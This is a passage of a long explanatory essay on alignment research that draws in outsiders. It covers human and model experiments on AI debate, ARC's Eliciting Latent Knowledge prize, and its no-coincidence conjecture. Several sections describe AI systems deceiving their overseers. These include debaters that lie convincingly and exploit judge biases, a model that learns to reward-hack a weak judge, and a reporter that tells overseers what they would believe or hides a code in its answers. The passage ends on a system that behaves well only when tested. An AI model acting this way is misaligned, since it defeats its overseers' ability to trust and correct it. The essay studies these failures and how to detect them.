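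The systems learn only to win, so they will learn to tell the truth only if true arguments win. This requires lying convincingly to be harder than exposing a lie, which depends on the judge. A judge who drops a prejudice once a debater points it out will reach better verdicts, but one who accepts whatever fits their existing opinions will reward the system that flatters those opinions. Irving and Askell suspect there is a threshold of ability above which debate corrects a judge's mistakes and below which it amplifies them. They call this only an intuition, and say nobody knows whether people are above the threshold. Better machine learning would not settle this, because it is a fact about people.

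### An experiment without AI

No AI system in 2019 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters too, which would make it a social science experiment. Two people know the answer to a question, and one argues for it while the other lies. A third person, who doesn't know the answer, judges. The experimenters want to know whether the winning strategy is honest.

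In an early prototype, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it to illustrate their claims. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel, which was the only thing they could not lie about. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. Irving and Askell did not trust this result, because a judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, and a human liar would probably stumble where an AI system might not. A good experiment needs a known answer, a plausible wrong one, debaters who know more than the judge, some facts that the judge can check, and no cues in a liar's manner that reveal the lie. Irving and Askell wanted help from social scientists because they have experience designing such experiments.

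They then listed seven questions. Three of them are how well untrained people judge, whether someone who judges well in one subject also does so in another, and whether teams judge better than individuals. These meet the four conditions better than most of MIRI's agenda does. An experimental psychologist can understand them in an afternoon, can use familiar methods, and can count correct verdicts. (Irving and Askell also invited economists, political scientists and lawyers, who have less obvious work to do here.)

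The link to safety is explicit but has several weak points. Developers would have to train their systems by debate. Results with human debaters would have to hold for AI debaters, which may lie much better. People who judge well when the experimenters know the answer would also have to judge well when nobody does. The test of success is also inconclusive, since failing to find a winning lie does not show that none exists.

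### Experiments with human judges

Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe what the OpenAI team, which included Irving, did in the second half of 2019. They took puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

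The team first planned to show finished debates to online workers and compare their verdicts with those of people who had read a single explanation or none. It dropped this plan partly because the workers hurried, but more because debates did not work reliably even when very clever judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team therefore made debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and decided afterwards what they had meant.

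The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question several copies of the opponent that cannot consult each other, so a liar who has not settled on a meaning in advance will give inconsistent answers. Human debaters could only approximate this, for example by playing in teams of two. Cross-examination did not help when a long argument had a flaw that the honest debater could not locate. Complexity theorists have since worked on this problem, for instance in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

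The first clear success with people came from New York University. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read, and the debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team and six members of the research team.

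Each judge stated a probability *p* for the correct answer without knowing which answer it was, and received a score of

> log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who stops immediately at 50 per cent scores −1. One who reaches 80 per cent after two extensions scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. Under this rule, judges do best on average if they report their real confidence and stop once another round would teach them too little.

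Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Nearly all judges initially thought the two answers about equally likely. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, and the expert had hidden the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of those after consultancies. More skilled debaters would miss less, whereas more skilled consultancy experts would hide evidence more often. However, the sample was small, and consultancies began four months after the debates. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage.

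Debate worked better with stronger AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, with stories from the same collection, and found that debate helped both human and model judges. Human judges were more accurate than model judges in every setup.

The people who supervise AI systems will often already have an opinion about the question at hand, and it may be wrong, whereas a judge who has not read a story has no opinion about it and can learn from every quotation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. These judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, which involve a single adviser. When the adviser argued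 against the initial belief of judges with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, though. The adviser is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. Real AI systems are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. They chose questions on which it was right 75 per cent of the time, so anyone could score about 75 per cent by always agreeing with it. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model got wrong. The arguments were not a full debate, because the two sides did not reply to each other.

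*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest human experiment, which is also among the largest. The 507 participants were recruited online and divided among five conditions. Each judged a claim about one of ten little-known scientific or technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the subject. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for three turns of at most 100 words. The share of correct verdicts rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

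The improvement is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap. The result of 57.6 per cent is also far below the 90 per cent that Barnes and colleagues wanted.

Carro and colleagues also answer Irving and Askell's question about teams. Irving and Askell had cited Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when judges are right more than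 half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. When judges instead discussed the case after the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

### From people to models

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Models cost less than people and never drop out, so researchers who began with a question about human judgement have increasingly studied model judges. Results with these judges are mixed. In the same experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts beforehand, so they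 had less to learn than the human judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helps a model judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One of these experiments comes closer than any of the human ones to the way developers would use debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. Without a critic, the model quickly began reward hacking, which means that it learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Its rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against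 each solution. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*.

Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained with the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Irving and Askell described the same danger, but with a person's bias rather than a model's.

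Seven years after Irving and Askell's appeal, researchers had taken up their question, but mostly without the social scientists they had hoped to attract. People from AI companies, AI research groups and computer science departments ran most of the experiments. Carro's team was a partial exception, since it included researchers at a neuroscience laboratory in Buenos Aires and at the Paris Brain Institute. In 2026 a group of psychologists and cognitive scientists proposed a workshop to bring in more of their colleagues. Some of the group were at the UK AI Security Institute, which has published its own questions for cognitive science. Their proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that their discipline has so far had only "a limited role" in developing leading AI systems. Irving and several of the same people also wrote *AI alignment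 is a human problem*, which describes the human judgements used in alignment as "strikingly under-examined".

### Ngo's and Dai's questions

The other two lists are much broader. *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (Ngo, 2019) groups 30 questions under understanding safety problems, solving them, forecasting AI, and improving the field itself. In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, Dai (2019) suggests that philosophers may have stayed away because they didn't know how many philosophical problems alignment contains. This is the first of the two diagnoses, that good problems exist and people need to hear about them. The table applies the four conditions to some items from each list.

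| Question | List | Clear statement | Agreed test | Fit with methods | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do teams judge debates better than individuals? | Irving and Askell | Yes | Yes, correct verdicts | Experimental psychology | Explicit |
| How can researchers test debate empirically? | Ngo | Yes | Mostly | Experimental psychology | Explicit elsewhere |
| Which techniques for studying animal brains will help in analysing AI systems? | Ngo | Partly | No | Neuroscience | Brief |
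| How can the concept of goal-directed behaviour become more specific and useful for AI? | Ngo | No | No | Philosophy | Plausible |
| How should an AI system combine the preferences of its users? | Dai | Partly | No | Philosophy, economics | Plausible |
| What is correct philosophical reasoning, and how could developers specify it for an AI system? | Dai | No | No | Philosophy | Plausible |

Dai's question about combining preferences seems the most promising of the philosophical ones, because economists have a mature theory of the subject. They can use it to work out which requirements on a voting rule are compatible, but they would first have to settle the philosophical question of which requirements an AI system ought to meet before proving anything useful. Dai gave each problem only a line or two. A forum member who welcomed the list said that more detail on each point, or links to posts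 with the context, would have improved it.

Ngo's item about testing debate is the clearest case of a question that was followed by research. But Ngo thanked Beth Barnes, who was working on OpenAI's experiments that autumn, for helping to compile the list, so the item described research that was already under way. Two of Dai's topics, logical counterfactuals and games between programs that can read each other's code, were already part of MIRI's research, where mathematicians and programmers had made most of the progress. Forum posts were still linking to Dai's list in April 2026. Many of these posts are other lists, newsletters and reviews of the field, which shows that people interested in alignment read the list but not that philosophers worked on its problems.

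Some questions of this kind had funding. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers about $120,000 in total, at $10,000 a month, for topics outside mainstream machine learning or for "researchers with unusual backgrounds". One of the 19 or so suggested topics was whether unlimited time and perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour would be enough to work out what that person wants. Another was how to define the right behaviour for an AI system. Christiano named three recipients of a preliminary round, with grants totalling $40,000, and later stopped making grants. With no agreed test, Christiano judged for himself which work was valuable. He expected to fund mostly areas he already understood, because those were easiest for him to evaluate, which would have made it harder for an outside expert with an unfamiliar approach to get a grant.

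### Experiments and clarification

Irving and Askell's question had practical advantages over the philosophical ones. Researchers could use puzzles with known answers, so people who disagreed about AI could still agree on a score. They could also learn from failures. When liars escaped through vague wording, Barnes and colleagues could invent a rule against it and try again. Debate also had support inside AI companies, which could pay for the work. These features made the question easy for outsiders to start on, but they also made it possible to do the work without outsiders. Once language models could argue, machine learning researchers could run the experiments themselves with volunteers from an online platform.

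Philosophers can reply that counting experiments is the wrong way to measure their contribution, because clarifying a question is progress. One commenter who replied to Dai, and whose priorities closely match Ngo's list, made a version of this argument. People often say that an AI system behaves "as if it's a rational agent", usually defined as acting to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The commenter found this definition unhelpful and thought philosophers were the best people to supply a better one. If philosophers could explain when it is useful to describe a trained network as having goals, researchers might be able to design tests for dangerous goals, which nobody can do now.

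Irving and Askell's own programme partly supports this reply. They suggest defining the right answer to a question as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases, which is related to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They admit that real people may not have stable values of this kind, though they hope debate can work anyway. Experimenters have avoided the difficulty by choosing physics puzzles and questions about stories. But developers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, including questions about values, and someone will have to define a correct verdict for those.

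The discussion under Dai's list also shows why such clarification is hard to organise. Dai thought that defining a rational agent by a utility function was appealing and had proved useful throughout economics, and was puzzled that anyone expected to do much better. Another commenter thought some of Dai's own questions, such as the nature of philosophy, were already closed, with unsatisfying answers, and predicted that asking people to keep working on them would only frustrate them. When Garrabrant and colleagues defined a logical inductor, they could show the definition's value by proving theorems with it. Neither Dai nor the commenter who wanted a better account of agency proposed a comparable way to tell whether someone had found one.

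## The Alignment Research Center's prize and its conjecture for complexity theorists

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, looked for a way to test ideas about alignment quickly and without experiments. Paul Christiano, who had co-written the FairBot paper and worked on debate at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. In January 2022 ARC offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. Three years later it published a precise conjecture for complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require.

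### The guarded diamond

ARC calls the prize problem Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) and illustrates it with a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors, locks and traps that its owner cannot operate it by hand, so an AI system runs it. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The owner rates some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate these ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

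A powerful search may find a plan too complicated for the owner to follow. The plan might stop a robber, or it might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would look the same. The predictor's internal calculations would differ, however, because it could hardly predict what a blocked camera will show without somehow representing the thing that blocks it. This information, which the network has but the video does not show, is the latent knowledge.

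The developers therefore train a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to judge its answers, which may include some tampering clumsy enough for anyone to notice. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in cases that people do not understand.

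But two different reporters would pass this training. The first, which ARC calls the direct translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
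| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data has no cases like the last row, because people would label them wrongly. If people have mislabelled other cases in the data, the human simulator will score better than the direct translator, since it makes the same mistakes. Training also tends to favour whatever is simpler or faster to compute, and imitating a person may be easier than translating from a network's alien representation of the world. ARC therefore suspects that better data will not be enough, and that the training has to reward something about how the reporter arrives at its answers.

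ELK makes the first section's request to "make the system honest" more definite. It concerns only plain facts, such as whether a camera shows what is in the room, so nobody has to decide what it means for an AI system to lie. It is also strongly linked to safety. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) points out that if a system would honestly tell its overseers whether they had missed anything that would change their minds, they could detect many other problems.

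### Builders and breakers

ARC treats research on ELK as a game. A Builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A Breaker then describes a possible world in which the trained reporter would give clearly wrong answers to simple questions. The Breaker does not have to show that this world is likely. A single good counterexample defeats the proposal, and the Builder has to repair it or start again. Someone who has never trained a network can play both parts without a computer.

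For example, a Builder might notice that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what is happening out of sight. The Builder could then propose rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Breaker responds with a reporter that uses this state to pick a random world that a person would find consistent with the video, and describes it. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more truthful than the human simulator's.

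The Builder can then reward only useful variation. A second AI system tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter does well if the guess is good. This was the most common kind of proposal among the prize winners. The Breaker first replies that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the Builder strips out differences in wording and requires all the answers to be consistent with one another, the reporter can still encode information in its answers about facts that nothing else settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Builder can forbid irrelevant questions, but when someone might have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter may then answer that question in whichever way suits the code.

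Another proposal, from Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, was to penalise a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. In mathematical terms, the reporter should be continuous. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, raising a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching the video can notice it. What happens in the room is almost the same in the ninth and tenth robberies, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe".

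The proposal fails because the developers would have to measure changes in the world by changes in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but reverses what it represents. An honest reporter would then have to be extremely discontinuous, so the penalty might favour the human simulator. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

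Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a counterexample works, so the game tests for failure fairly well. It is worse at confirming success, because a proposal that survives may be a solution or may have a counterexample that nobody has found yet. The Breaker's worlds may also be too pessimistic. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded that such situations may never come up in practice, but it wanted a strategy that would work even if they did. After the contest, ARC researcher Mark Xu put the chance of a complete solution of this kind at perhaps one in three. A critic thought that demanding a complete solution excluded the most promising approaches, since many reporters fit the same data and researchers can choose between them only by assuming something about the predictor's structure.

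### The prize

To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the Breaker would need a new one. ARC offered $5,000 for such a proposal and up to $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea looked promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, the main purpose was to find people for ARC to hire. ARC then had only two researchers, and it worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The same post warned that most entrants would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and called the problem "pretty vaguely defined".

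*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. Marks received the largest sum, $20,000. ARC had received 197 proposals by the February deadline. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in *ELK prize results* (2022) that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It could group about 90 per cent of them into a handful of families. This is partly a good sign, because people who had spent a few weeks on ELK must have understood the problem to reach the same ideas as the people who invented it. But it also means that 197 proposals added rather little to what two or three researchers had worked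 out by themselves. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, which are hard to avoid when the people who set a problem must also decide what counts as progress on it.

The contest may have helped its entrants more than it helped research on ELK. Marks had been working on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory and geometry, and later took up interpretability. According to *Sam Marks*, a profile by MATS, a fellowship programme for alignment researchers, Marks now leads a safety team at Anthropic that works on honesty and oversight. Jacob Hilton, another winner, also began in pure mathematics, with a doctorate in set theory, and became ARC's executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. But Hilton had already worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, so the prize was not what brought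 Hilton into the field.

Several other winners were established in alignment, including Abram Demski of MIRI and Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debate experiments. The Alignment Research Center's *Full-time researchers* lists five people, and Hilton is the only one who also appears among the named prizewinners. The contest was therefore not obviously a better way to hire staff than an ordinary advertisement. Its wider influence is harder to measure. For a couple of months ELK was a main topic of conversation among young alignment researchers in Berkeley, who organised weekend retreats about it. Some of them took up alignment research seriously as a result, though the researcher John Wentworth has since used ELK as an example of why newcomers give up.

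*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) soon followed with a second contest, which offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem from MIRI's agenda. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports that the contest attracted 118 submissions, of which seven won $5,000 to $16,000 and five received $1,000 each. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralization, had also won an ELK prize, so the two contests drew at least some of the same people. The organisers had not designed the contest to attract established researchers. They would have preferred to grade entries precisely, but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to do so.

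### Problems that outsiders do solve

Prize contests have worked considerably better elsewhere. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then posted through InnoCentive, which runs such contests. More than 12,000 scientists took an interest, and outsiders solved about 30 per cent of the problems. Scientists were more likely to submit a winning solution when the problem lay further from their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to people from other fields bringing methods that the specialists have not tried.

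This is encouraging for anyone who wants to involve outside experts in alignment, but the companies' problems had several advantages over ELK. If a company wants a cheaper way to make a certain compound at 99 per cent purity, chemists can test a proposed method in a laboratory and see whether it works. The company already has a use for the compound, so the solver need not understand its business or ask whether the compound is worth making. Before any outsider saw the problem, somebody had done the preparatory work that Simon described.

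ELK's entrants, by contrast, first had to learn what ARC meant by a counterexample, and nobody could test a proposal in a laboratory. The 30 per cent figure applies only to problems that companies chose to post, presumably because they could specify what they wanted. The scientists also chose which problems to attempt, so the result does not show that a randomly chosen outsider will do better than a specialist. It suggests that distance from a field can help once someone has stated a problem well, but it gives no reason to think that a larger prize would have produced a solution to ELK.

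### Heuristic arguments

ARC meanwhile looked for mathematics that might make ELK more precise. Its next step was a paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem that ARC called "currently central" to its approach to ELK. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which treat things as independent until somebody points out a connection between them.

Mathematicians often use such arguments. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime in about one in 14², or 196, cases. This is not a proof, and the estimate is too low, partly because an odd number plus two is always odd. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate without proving anything about how primes behave in general. A heuristic argument is thus always open to revision, but it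 can still be good evidence.

ARC hoped to find heuristic arguments that explain what a neural network does. In the vault, an explanation of the predictor's normal behaviour would trace the picture of a diamond on the video to a diamond in the room. If the predictor forecasts the same picture for a new plan, but the usual explanation does not account for it, something else is producing the picture and the owner should be suspicious. ARC calls this check mechanistic anomaly detection. It would let the owner reject the plan without a reporter that can describe what went wrong.

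All this assumes that such explanations exist. A sceptic might say that a large network works because billions of numbers happen to fit together, and that there is nothing more to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to turn this disagreement into mathematics. It starts from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians have long believed, without a proof, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent, they would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

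### The conjecture

ARC states its version for reversible circuits. A circuit takes a string of bits, passes it through a sequence of small components called gates, and produces another string. It is reversible if no gate ever turns two different inputs into the same output, so that the whole circuit merely shuffles the possible strings. ARC considers circuits *C* that turn strings of 3*n* bits into strings of 3*n* bits. Let P(*C*) be the following property:

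> *C* never turns a string ending in *n* zeros into a string ending in *n* zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a reversible circuit *C* and a string of advice *w* and satisfies two conditions:

- For every *C* that has property P, there is some *w*, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which V(*C*, *w*) = 1.
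- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such *w*.

Every circuit with this property has a short explanation that V will accept, but no advice will make V accept a typical random circuit.

A random circuit would have the property only by an outrageous coincidence. The table shows why, in general and for *n* = 20, by treating the circuit as a completely random shuffle of the strings.

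| Quantity | In general | For *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that end in *n* zeros | 2²ⁿ | About 1.1 trillion |
| Chance that the output for one of them also ends in *n* zeros | 2⁻ⁿ | About 1 in a million |
| Expected number of these inputs whose outputs do so | 2ⁿ | About a million |
| Chance that none of them does | About e^(−2ⁿ) | About 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

There are 2²ⁿ such inputs because the first 2*n* bits are free, and the expected number is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. A circuit with the property would have to avoid something that ought to happen a million times. ARC suggests a standard kind of random circuit with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate handles three bits. For *n* = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this kind, so luck should not produce even one with the property. (The calculation relies on another conjecture, that random reversible circuits of sufficient depth behave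 like random shuffles.)

Nevertheless, it is easy to design a circuit that has the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in *n* zeros into one ending in *n* ones. The advice for this circuit could be that each bit goes through a single gate that flips it. According to the conjecture, V can recognise a reason of this kind in every circuit that has the property.

### Why 99 per cent

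A single input can show that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that a circuit has it requires ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs, and nobody knows a way to do this with a short certificate for every circuit. If V had to reject all circuits without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that for any kind of search where a short certificate can prove that a solution exists, a short certificate can also prove when there is none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC.

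The weaker requirement lets V make mistakes on unusual circuits. Take a circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. For each choice of the first *n* bits, the circuit is in effect a random shuffle of the other 2*n*, and a similar calculation gives an expected count of one. If the scrambling ignores the first *n* bits, the same 2ⁿ cases repeat for every choice, and the chance that the whole circuit has the property is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V may be unable to determine whether a given circuit of this kind has the property. But random circuits almost never leave their first *n* bits alone, so V can accept every circuit that does, given advice stating that it does.

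ARC had tried simpler statements first. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always gives 1. V could then try a few random inputs and accept if they all gave 1, without needing advice. Another concerned networks of points and lines that contain far more triangles than expected by chance. ARC proved this one, but it was true for a relatively uninteresting reason, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other shapes. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to capture what it cared about. Like the statistician and the mathematician in the first section's honesty example, ARC had replaced a vague question with precise ones, but it checked whether they had become trivial and discarded those that had.

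Complexity theorists can start on the final version of the conjecture without knowing anything about AI, and its statement suits their methods well. An ARC researcher with a doctorate from Columbia's theory group reported in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many complexity theorists think it is false. ARC's evidence for it is mostly intuition. Its researchers looked at small reversible circuits with the property and always found very obvious structure, but large ones may not have it.

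One critic in the discussion argued that most true mathematical statements are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. The critic cited a theorem of Gödel's that some true statements have only enormously long proofs. ARC replied that V need not check proofs, and that the principle applies only to coincidences so unlikely that one would not expect to find any in the collection. The critic thought any system of heuristic arguments would have the same kind of blind spot as a system of proofs. Nobody in the discussion settled the question.

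ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, mathematicians probably cannot prove it from their standard axioms, because they could never rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Theorists might still refute it, or find a particular V that convinces most people it is true without a proof. The conjecture is much more precise than ELK, but like the prize contest, it has a better test for failure than for success.

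The conjecture has attracted some work from outside ARC. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Other researchers have looked for a version about neural networks. They found that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs if the function applied at each neuron averages to zero over normally distributed inputs, and they proposed using these networks in place of random circuits.

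### From circuits back to the diamond

Suppose a complexity theorist found a convincing V. To help the owner of the vault, ARC would still need to establish four things:

1. Trained neural networks also have explanations of the relevant kind.
2. Developers can find these explanations in a reasonable time.
3. The explanations reveal when a particular output has an abnormal cause.
4. An abnormal cause is a reliable enough sign of tampering or other danger.

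The first step relies on an analogy. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, and ARC regards this as the surprising property that needs explaining. But a result about strings of zeros would not imply that such an explanation exists. The conjecture is more useful as a test of ARC's general outlook. ARC says that if the conjecture were false, it might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. A theorist who refuted it could therefore save ARC years of work, though the refutation alone would not make any AI system safer.

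An explanation might also be true but unhelpful. A participant in the discussion asked what would happen if a network did well mainly because it had memorised a huge, compressed table of facts. An ARC researcher answered that the explanation would contain such facts too, for instance that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". The participant thought this left out the hard part of alignment, which is recognising catastrophic behaviour and convincing others that it is catastrophic.

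The conjecture is only that suitable advice exists, and it does not address how to find explanations. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond how it behaves. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an explanation could exist but be infeasible to find. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before it becomes hard to recognise.

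The third step, mechanistic anomaly detection, is the weakest. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Winer cannot explain how it would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can, although many of them remain optimistic. ARC has mostly put it aside. This step connects an explanation of the predictor with the theft of the diamond, so for now complexity theorists are working on a precise problem whose link to ELK has not been established.

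The last step has received less attention, partly because it depends on the previous one. A new camera would also change how the picture of the diamond is produced, and an alarm that went off for every harmless change would soon be useless.

### ARC's problems in 2026

By June 2026 the no-coincidence principle was still part of ARC's agenda. It was the reason to expect that unusual behaviour in a network has a structural cause. Winer described much of this part of the agenda as half-baked, because ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer thought that finding good examples would be a major success, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

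Most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent progress concerns a more modest question. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC now tries to estimate a network's average behaviour better than running it on random inputs would. This matters for safety because a system might cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, and tests on a million inputs would probably miss it. ARC wants to use the network's weights to calculate how likely such behaviour is.

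Winer illustrates the difference by asking whether more of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number with an even count scores +1 and each with an odd count −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. An estimate of ARC's kind treats every unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so the 1,000 results shift the average by only 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong if the numbers have hidden structure, but ARC expects that someone could then point out the structure and correct the estimate. The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, an assumption that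 would fail for an AI system that behaves well only when it is being tested.

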